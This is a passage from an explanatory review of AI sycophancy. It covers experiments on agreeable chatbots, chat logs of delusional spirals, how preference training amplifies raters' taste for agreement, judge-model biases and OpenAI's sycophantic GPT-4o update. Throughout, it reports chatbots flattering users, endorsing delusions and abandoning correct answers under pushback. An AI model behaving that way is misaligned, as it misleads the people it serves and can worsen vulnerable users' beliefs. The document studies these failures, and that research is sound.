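Confirmation bias can produce false certainty even with an impartial assistant. Suppose the restaurant is fine and a user sees 100 randomly chosen reviews, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad. If she weighed them correctly, she would become almost certain that it was fine. But suppose she suspects that it has gone downhill and gives each good review only half the weight it deserves, perhaps because she thinks the owner's friends write them. The 60 good reviews then count as 30, so the bad reviews outweigh them by ten. If she started out 50% sure that the restaurant had gone downhill, she would now be 98% sure.

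A sycophantic assistant makes this worse by also changing the mix of reviews, and the user's questions can do the same. Batista and Griffiths cite research which found that people tend to search the internet for narrow terms such as "caffeine health risks", when "caffeine health effects" would bring up both sides, and don't notice that their searches are slanted. Accurate answers to such questions will still give the user one-sided evidence.

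Users may also count the same evidence more than once. In both models, every reply contains a new observation, but a real assistant may repeat an argument in different words or support a theory with something the user told it earlier. A careful reasoner would give the repetition no extra weight, but it may feel like further confirmation, especially if several days have passed.

In Chandra and colleagues' model, the harm comes from the user's assumption that the assistant is impartial, and this assumption seems to be common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants often described agreeable models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The models had the most influence on people who considered them objective.

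### Experiments on quarrels, politics and everyday decisions

Cheng and colleagues studied people who asked for advice about a quarrel. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer of every post to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average.

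Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, people imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with an assistant set up to be either agreeable or critical.

| Experiment | Belief in being right, agreeable against critical | Willingness to make amends, agreeable against critical |
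|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live conversations, the differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. When asked to write to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. A warm tone made no clear difference to people's judgements. People trusted a reply less when the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI, but it influenced their view of the quarrel just as much.

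The effect may be partly because the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This resembles the selective use of true facts in the Bayesian models, since a reply can be accurate about everything the user did and felt but still leave out what would change the user's mind.

The experiments don't show how much the agreeable assistant changed people's views compared with no advice. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some or all of the difference could therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the third experiment, nobody established who had been at fault, so some of the people who felt sure they were right may have been right. The experiments also measured what people intended to do straight after one exchange, not whether they made up with the other person.

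*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in politics, in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots also made people more inclined to think they were better than average. But the researchers had instructed these chatbots to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the same experiments.

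#### Evidence that ordinary advice moderates people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence against the view that assistants generally push people further in the direction they already lean. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger, how much to invest in a fund or how much tax someone owed. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked for about three minutes to an assistant running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

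The assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings made more similar choices if they talked to it than if they decided without it. The gap between their choices was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of people's choices. Conlon and Schwardmann found at least weak evidence of convergence in ten of the 30 decisions and of divergence in only one. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the assistant would drive choices further apart.

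In conversations where the researchers told the assistant to help people feel confident in their leaning, the gap shrank less, but it did not become clearly wider than it was without any conversation. Sycophancy therefore had the effect its critics fear, but the useful information in the advice outweighed it. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary assistant improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

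Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, as the informed user does in Chandra and colleagues' model. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than those who used it less. But the frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have paid more attention to the advice.

These results don't rule out the loop. Most participants were new to the problem and had little attachment to their first leaning, whereas someone who has suspected a colleague of sabotage for months may ignore the 38% of considerations that point the other way. Participants also had only one short conversation about each decision, but the loop requires the user to return with a firmer belief and receive evidence chosen to match it. Even twelve net confirmations would take at least twelve exchanges.

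The results probably differ from those of the number puzzle because the assistant in the puzzle left out evidence against the user's view. Someone who sees only 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24 learns nothing that counts against "going up in twos", whereas someone who hears three arguments for investing in a fund and two against has both sides to weigh. The share of opposing evidence in the replies may therefore matter more than how flattering they sound. Consistent with this, choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's data converged more when the assistant raised a larger share of opposing arguments.

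#### Whether people want more agreement

People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones, and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the market rewards sycophancy. Developers who train models on users' approval could make them more sycophantic without meaning to.

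By contrast, when Conlon and Schwardmann made an ordinary assistant more sycophantic, people rated it as less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The two results are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of agreement with a larger amount. People may dislike criticism without wanting unlimited praise. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

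If this is right, an assistant with an ordinary level of sycophancy may do little harm in most conversations but considerable harm to a few people who talk to it for a very long time about one idea. That is a greater risk than every assistant becoming steadily more flattering.

### Delusions in long conversations

Some people have developed or deepened delusional beliefs during long conversations with chatbots, such as the belief that the chatbot was conscious or that they had made a fundamental discovery in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 such cases, some with very serious consequences.

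Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, attribute these cases to a feedback loop between the user's biases and the chatbot's tendencies. They argue that people with certain mental health conditions face a higher risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, so they might need far fewer than twelve confirmations. Isolation also removes the friends and colleagues who might disagree. The researchers simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot, and each side's paranoia increased the other's. Because a model played the user, the simulation is evidence only about the chatbot's side of the loop.

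Real conversations provide better evidence. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. An earlier analysis of these logs, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages.

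Mehta and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades with every turn. The model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user than when it included only the user's influence on the chatbot. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but lost half its strength in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer.

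The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that OLMo 2 stuck to wrong answers presented as its own. The two Bayesian models leave this influence out. Their assistant responds only to the user's latest opinion, so a user who began to have doubts would soon receive evidence supporting those doubts. A real chatbot can keep supporting a theory after the user's enthusiasm has faded, because its earlier endorsements are still in the conversation. Starting a new conversation removes those endorsements, unless the product carries over memories from earlier conversations.

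None of this proves that chatbots caused the delusions. A person who is becoming unwell may write more and more delusional messages whatever the chatbot replies. The chatbot's agreement would then precede the worst messages and help predict them without causing them. Only an experiment could settle the question, and Mehta and colleagues point out that trying to induce delusions in people would be unethical.

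The logs also can't show how common such cases are, or how many would have occurred without chatbots. All 19 people came forward because they believed that chatbots had harmed them, and the study had no comparison group of similar people who used chatbots without harm or didn't use them. Business Standard (2026) reported that OpenAI made a similar point about the earlier analysis and added that the results didn't reflect its newest models. At least ten of the 19 had mainly used the older GPT-4o.

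Later models vary in how they behave over long conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis et al., 2026) cites a benchmark that found GPT-5 much less sycophantic than GPT-4o over simulated 20-turn conversations. An April 2026 study, reported by 404 Media, tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a simulated user who showed signs of delusion. The safer models became more cautious as the conversation went on. But Stanford researchers replayed parts of real delusional conversations to GPT-5.4 and found that it showed more delusional behaviour when they included more of the earlier messages. A test that gives a model only the user's latest message could therefore make it look safer than it would be after weeks of conversation.

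## How raters' and developers' biases enter training and release

Even a mild bias in raters' choices matters, because training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit.

### How training amplifies a preference

Suppose a rater compares two answers, A and B. A reward model gives them the scores r(A) and r(B), and the developer adjusts the reward model until its scores predict raters' choices as well as possible. In the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

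P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The lead can also be calculated from raters' choices, because it equals the natural logarithm of the odds that they choose A. If raters choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so that answer's reward is higher by ln 1.5, about 0.41.

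The developer then trains the assistant to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. A number *b* sets the size of the penalty, and a smaller *b* allows more drift. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the DPO method of training directly on pairs of answers, sets out the best solution to this problem:

new probability = original probability × e^(r/b) / Z

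Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels out when we compare two answers, so training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/b). With b at 0.1, the odds of the agreeable answer are multiplied by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58. An assistant that gave the agreeable answer half the time before training will give it 98% of the time afterward, even though raters rejected that answer in 40% of their comparisons.

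The table shows how often the assistant gives the agreeable answer after training, starting from an even split.

| Raters choose the agreeable answer | b = 1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 56% of the time | 56% | 77% | 92% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 88% | 98% |

When *b* is 1, the assistant reproduces the raters' split, and any smaller value exaggerates it. The result also depends on how often the assistant gave the agreeable answer before training, because this kind of training has little to amplify if the model almost never gave it. If raters choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time and *b* is 0.1, an assistant that originally gave that answer 10% of the time would end at 87%, and one that gave it 0.01% of the time would end at 0.6%.

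The calculation assumes that one score per answer can describe all the raters' choices, that the reward model has learned those scores exactly, and that training reaches the best solution. In practice, reward models learn from limited data, and developers usually stop training before it reaches that solution. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but its best solution is the same, so the calculation also applies to it.

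The example also assumes that the two answers are equally good apart from the agreement. Suppose instead that the agreeable answer is wrong, and that raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 70% of the time when neither agrees with the user. If the two preferences are additive, the correct answer leads by ln(0.7/0.3) − ln 1.5, or about 0.44, and training cuts the wrong answer's share from 50% to about 1%. Raters' preference for agreement therefore does the most harm on questions where they can't tell which answer is right.

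Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out more generally when this kind of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes a model more sycophantic. They found that raters can choose the agreeable answer more often than not without making the model more sycophantic. Suppose an agreeable answer wins 60% of the time against each of nine rival answers but only 1% of the time against a tenth, an excellent correction. It wins 54% of all comparisons, but its reward is slightly lower than its rivals' on average, because it is far below the correction's reward and only a little above the others'. Gentle training would then make the model less agreeable. Under strong training, a few answers with extremely high rewards can matter more than the averages.

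They also measured how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more replies and keeping the one with the highest reward made sycophancy more likely on these questions and less likely on the others.

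Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of replies that agree with a mistaken user. In the example with the even split, a penalty of 0.41 would exactly cancel the effect of the raters' preference. To apply the penalty, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and has to know when the user is mistaken. They proved that their version of the penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it.

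### What human raters favour

The best-known evidence that raters reward agreement comes from Anthropic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from the company's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used these comparisons to fit a statistical model that predicted which answer the rater had chosen. It was right for 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as accurate as a large preference model trained on the same data.

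Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but in the idealised calculation even a 56% preference becomes 92% when *b* is 0.1.

Part of this preference may be reasonable. An answer that suits a user's stated preferences, such as a vegetarian recipe for a vegetarian, is a better answer, and the analysis grouped such preferences with mistaken beliefs. The same researchers therefore ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic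 reply, but the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

The 95% figure overstates the preference for agreement, because the bare corrections gave no details and the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. Human raters generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. These raters couldn't use the internet and had not expressed the misconceptions themselves, so they probably made mistakes because they couldn't check the answers rather than because they wanted to hear their own views.

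That wish could matter more when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent people, because users with a mistaken belief will tend to reward replies that share it. They have not tested this, but it would fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that people rated agreeable replies about their own quarrels more highly than critical ones.

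Raters' preferences also cannot explain all sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when it began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* followed models through each stage of training and found that they became more likely to abandon a correct answer under pushback after fine-tuning on example conversations, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced this tendency in the Tülu 3 models but increased it in OLMo 2. Developers who attribute sycophancy only to raters may therefore overlook the effect of the example conversations they wrote or chose themselves.

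#### Length, lists and jargon

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined how reward models pick up raters' preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train several reward models, people chose the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. These figures alone don't show a bias, since a well-organised answer may also be more complete, and an expert is more likely to use technical terms.

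The researchers isolated each feature by having a model rewrite answers to exaggerate that feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. In one rewritten answer about exercise, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those made by four reward models.

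The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Their preference for structure mostly matched people's, but on jargon and vagueness their choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Across the five features tested, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36). The reward models had probably learned that technical language often accompanies good answers, and then rewarded it even where it made an answer worse. If so, the bias comes from what the models inferred from the ratings, and more careful raters would only partly correct it.

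Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost reduced the reward models' disagreement with people only modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Fixing one feature at a time may also strengthen other biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length alone can redirect training towards other features that raters like, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence.

The original preference for longer answers can be very small. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier research in which training greatly amplified a slight skew towards longer answers.

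#### Confidence and tired raters

Raters who can't check an answer may also judge it by how sure it sounds. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers trusted answers more when they began with "I am sure". This suggests that raters would reward such wording, though the readers were estimating accuracy, not choosing between answers. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare models' answers. It warns that users may favour longer, more confident or emoji-filled replies and may not read both answers carefully, but it does not measure these effects.

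Developers often check the quality of ratings by seeing whether several people agree on the same pair of answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this check misses errors that raters share because they work under the same conditions. If everyone is paid per comparison and is tired by the afternoon, they may all skim and choose the answer with the neater layout, and their agreement would look like evidence of quality. A developer could look for these shared errors by giving the same pairs to rested raters with more time and comparing the choices.

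### What models favour when they act as raters

Model raters are cheaper than human raters, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes them as integral to training reward models. Their best-known biases are favoring answers in a particular position (first or second), longer answers, and answers they wrote themselves.

Models acting as judges are now much less biased by the order of the answers they compare. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven models as judges on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They measured the share of verdicts that changed between paired prompts and subtracted the share that changed when they asked the same question again. They called a judge biased only if the remaining effect was clearly larger than 5 verdicts in 100. The five judges from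 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped.

Shuffling the answers shown to raters turns a preference for one position into noise, which reduces the effect of order on training. A preference for long answers still pushes the assistant toward longer answers, because shuffling doesn't change their length.

Judges now seem to differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiment, all five of the 2026 judges counted as biased when the better answer was padded with extra words, which suggests that they marked padding down. This departed from their instructions to ignore length,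 but padding wastes readers' time, and many developers would welcome a rater that penalised it.

Sycophancy may be a more serious problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The sycophantic answers were blatant, with phrases such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", and people may react differently to subtler agreement. Newer models have since replaced all three judges, but the result still shows that developers can't assume that replacing human raters with models will remove a preference for sycophantic answers.

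Self-preference is harder to establish. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that models judging answers about images tended to give their own answers higher scores. *Judging the Judges* found no uniform link between a judge's preferences and its own model family. A judge may also score its own answers higher because they are better. And if a model applies the same standards when writing and judging, it will tend to score its own answers highly even without recognizing them.

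Researchers can separate these explanations by changing only the name of an answer's supposed author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias verdicts in both directions. Developers can avoid this bias by leaving out the labels, but they can't remove the style, so a judge may still favor answers from a closely related model because of shared habits.

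Pressure to cut costs may also bring back biases that newer judges have largely lost. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight models that return only a probability for each option, with no written explanation. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much to run as the 2026 judges and gave more consistent verdicts on repeated runs, but the order of the answers affected all eight. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Well-calibrated probabilities did not protect the models from bias. A developer who used such a model to rate millions of answers could unintentionally train an assistant to avoid any warmth.

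### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has said that its choice of training signals and its reading of the test results led it to release a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

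OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update was meant to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective, but that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The resulting replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that memory of earlier conversations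 sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to the signals, but an invented example shows how adding a signal can reverse the outcome. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.3 more reward than a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the flattering reply 0.6 more. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the honest reply leads by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. With *b* at 0.1, training would cut flattery from half of the replies to 23%. If the primary signal has only 60% of the weight, the flattering reply leads by 0.06, and training would raise flattery to 65%. A developer who examined each signal separately would find no change, because only the weights differ.

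#### What the tests showed and why OpenAI released the update

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The new model's users seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said that GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about a change in tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

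OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the impressions of some testers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The user trial could not have settled the question because it measured whether users liked the new model's replies, and rewarding the model for replies that users liked was part of what had gone wrong. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the trial. The trial and the thumbs signal therefore largely measured the same thing, though they looked like two pieces of evidence in the update's favour. Both also came from the people who had asked the questions, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suspect that this arrangement produces the most sycophancy.

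Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, let some users opt in to trying new models early, and announce even subtle updates. In the first account, it had said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback. That may help with flattery only if users eventually tire of it.

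#### Whether OpenAI's staff showed a cognitive bias

Neither account mentions confirmation bias or overconfidence. The company accepted the evidence that favoured a release and discounted the evidence against it, but that is not enough to show confirmation bias. Someone without that bias might have made the same choice, because numbers from many users often deserve more weight than a few people's vague unease.

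Suppose that one update in 20 is seriously flawed, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 40% of the sound ones. Their unease then doubles the odds of a serious flaw from 1 in 19 to 2 in 19, or a probability of just under 10%. Holding the update back would still be right if a flawed release did more than about ten times as much harm as a delay, and if the delay revealed the flaw. The choice to release the update may therefore have come from misjudging those harms, without any bias in how anyone read the evidence.

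Showing confirmation bias would require evidence that staff treated similar findings differently depending on which conclusion they supported. For example, staff might have released updates that testers disliked and users liked, but asked for more tests when testers liked an update and users didn't. OpenAI has published no such comparison. Knowing the outcome also makes the testers' warning look clearer than it was. Sovrano and colleagues tested models for this hindsight effect.

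The evidence for overconfidence is slightly more specific, since OpenAI expected "a fairly subtle update" and therefore did not announce it in advance. That expectation was wrong, but anyone who makes many forecasts will get some wrong. Establishing overconfidence would require a record of how sure the staff were before each release and how often they were right. The simplest explanation, which involves no cognitive bias, is that the company's release process did not test for sycophancy, so it had no measurement of sycophancy to weigh against the favourable results.

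### Studies of software developers

Researchers have observed cognitive biases in programmers who use AI. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched seven students and seven professionals work for an hour each on their own projects, using whichever assistant they liked and thinking aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a line or asking the assistant a question. They sorted 90 known biases into 15 categories with a psychologist's help, then marked each action that seemed to show a bias.

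| Type of action | Actions | Marked as biased | Later undone or discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving the assistant | 808 | 456 (56.4%) | 238 (29.5%) |
| Not involving the assistant | 1,205 | 527 (43.7%) | 267 (22.2%) |
| All | 2,013 | 983 (48.8%) | 505 (25.1%) |

Interactions with the assistant accounted for 46% of the biased actions, according to the paper's counts. The abstract gives this figure as 56.4%, which is instead the share of interactions with the assistant that the researchers marked as biased.

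"Instant gratification", or preferring a quick result despite later drawbacks, was the most common category, with 156 of the actions involving the assistant. One participant pasted in page-styling code from ChatGPT that he wasn't sure would work, and it overwrote his existing styles and broke the page. "Suggester preference", or accepting a suggestion because it came from an automated source, was second, with 102 actions. Fixation on a first assumption was less common, but participants later undid 43% of the actions that showed it. One participant repeatedly ran the same faulty code and blamed the programming environment before noticing that she had given the wrong file location.

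Some of the biases are doubtful if a bias is a systematic departure from good judgement. Pasting in code one is unsure about can be sensible when running it takes seconds and undoing it takes one click. "Humanization" included saying "please" and "thank you" to the assistant, which shows courtesy or habit, not necessarily a false belief. The bias label also barely predicted whether an action would fail. Participants undid 29.8% of the biased actions involving the assistant and about 29% of the unbiased ones, a figure inferred from the counts.

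The researchers had first used an older set of categories, drawn up before AI assistants existed, and found a similar gap between the two types of action: 53.7% of those involving the assistant counted as biased, against 42.7% of the rest. This makes it less likely that the gap arose because they designed the new categories with AI assistants in mind. Still, the assistant might not have caused the gap. People may turn to it for the parts of a task they understand least, where they would make more errors of judgement anyway. By the older categories, 47.1% of all actions were biased, hardly more than the 45.7% in an earlier study of programmers working without AI. With only 14 participants, a few people's habits could also account for much of the gap.

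Zhou and colleagues also asked 22 other developers how to avoid these biases. The developers' suggestions included writing the tests before the code, asking the assistant for several alternatives and trying to solve a problem before consulting it. The researchers did not test whether any of these work.

#### What carries over to teams that build assistants

Assistant developers also write code, often with an assistant's help, so the findings apply fairly directly to that part of their work. A developer who fixates on one explanation for a bug in a web page could do the same with a bug in a training run, and might take days to discover the mistake because training is slow and expensive.

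The findings have much less clear implications for the decisions that shape an assistant's character, such as how to instruct raters, how much weight to give each reward signal and whether to release a model. A programmer usually learns within minutes whether the code works, but a team that chooses between two reward signals may not learn for months which was better, and may never find out what the other would have done. Slow and ambiguous feedback gives people fewer chances to correct a mistaken belief, so bias might do more harm in these decisions. But such teams decide together, with test results and members who can object, whereas Zhou and colleagues watched people working alone.

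There is little direct evidence about these teams. OpenAI was unusually candid in its two accounts, but they cover a single failure, and the company was describing its own mistake. They also omit who argued for what and how confident anyone was. A better study would ask staff to write down, before seeing test results, what they expected and which result would change their minds. Comparing these notes with later decisions, across releases that went well and badly, could show whether staff held unwelcome results to a higher standard than welcome ones.

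## False consensus in models and among designers

A developer who likes short answers may assume that most users do too, which would be an example of the false consensus effect. If she is wrong, the assistant will suit her better than it suits them. An assistant can make a similar mistake when a user asks it what most people think.

### What the standard test measures

Researchers still use the test that Ross and colleagues introduced. They ask people to choose between two options and to estimate how many others would choose each, then compare the two groups' estimates for the same option:

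gap = average estimate for option 1 among those who chose it − average estimate for option 1 among those who chose option 2

In the sandwich-board study, one group's estimate was 62% and the other's was 33%. Both were estimating the same percentage, so at least one group was wrong, but that doesn't mean anyone reasoned badly.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this objection in 1989. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain it with an urn that holds an unknown mixture of red and blue chips. If every mixture is equally likely, the best first guess is that half the chips are blue. Someone who draws a blue chip should raise that guess, because a mostly blue urn is more likely to produce one. After *n* draws, of which *k* were blue, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of

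(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Drawing one blue chip therefore gives an estimate of 2/3 blue, and drawing one red chip gives 1/3. A person's own choice is like a single draw from the population. People who know nothing else about the population should estimate that 67% of others would choose as they did, so the estimates of people who chose differently would be 33 points apart without anyone making an error. By this standard, the gap in the sandwich-board study was slightly too small.

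Students do know something about other students, though, and the more people know, the less their own choice should matter. Dawes's formula gives the first guess of 50% the same weight as two people's answers. If a person's existing knowledge is worth the answers of *r* randomly chosen people, the same reasoning gives

gap = 1 / (r + 1)

When *r* is 2, the gap is 33 points. When *r* is 19, it is 5 points.

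The gap also doesn't show whether people guess too high or too low overall. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, cite a worldwide survey in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people thought that only 43% were. If willing people guessed 50% and unwilling people guessed 30%, the test would show a gap of 20 points, although both groups underestimated support.

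#### Isolating the error

Krueger and Clement tested Dawes's explanation by telling people what others had chosen. They asked 222 students to imagine the sandwich-board study. Students who would have worn the board estimated the share of people who would agree to wear it at 20 points higher than students who wouldn't have. Krueger and Clement then told the students that 20 randomly chosen participants had all agreed. This should have shrunk the gap to about 4 points, but it was still 15.

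The students may not have believed that 20 people in a row would agree to wear a sandwich board. In another of the experiments, which avoids this problem, 97 students said whether criticism hurt them terribly, then learned how one randomly chosen person had supposedly answered. Students who had said yes and were told the other person said no estimated that 59% of people would say yes. Those who had said no and were told the other person said yes estimated 47%. Each group knew of one yes and one no, so by Dawes's reasoning their estimates should have been the same.

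Even this difference may have a partly reasonable cause. People who take criticism badly may have friends who do too, and so have seen more evidence that the trait is common. Their mistake would be to treat their friends as a fair sample of the public. A developer who mostly talks to other developers could make the same mistake about users.

### False consensus in four older models

In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave four of Ross and colleagues' stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model played 40 students, half Korean and half European American. In one story, a class votes on whether to write term papers individually or in groups. In another, a shopper who praised a supermarket on film must decide whether to let the chain use the film in an advertisement.

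The table shows the gap in percentage points for each story, with the 1977 results for people.

| Story | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual or group term paper | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Signing the supermarket release | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Paying or contesting a speeding fine | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Voting on a space programme | 17.2 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

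Choi and colleagues conclude that the models show false consensus, though generally less than people do. The gap was similar across all four stories for people but varied widely for each model. Mixtral's gap of 40.5 points on the supermarket story is larger than Dawes's formula would justify even under complete ignorance.

The number of characters makes the evidence look stronger than it is. On the term-paper story, Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% would choose individual papers every time it had supposedly chosen that option, and 40% every time it had supposedly chosen the other. Its 80 replies therefore provide little more evidence than two would.

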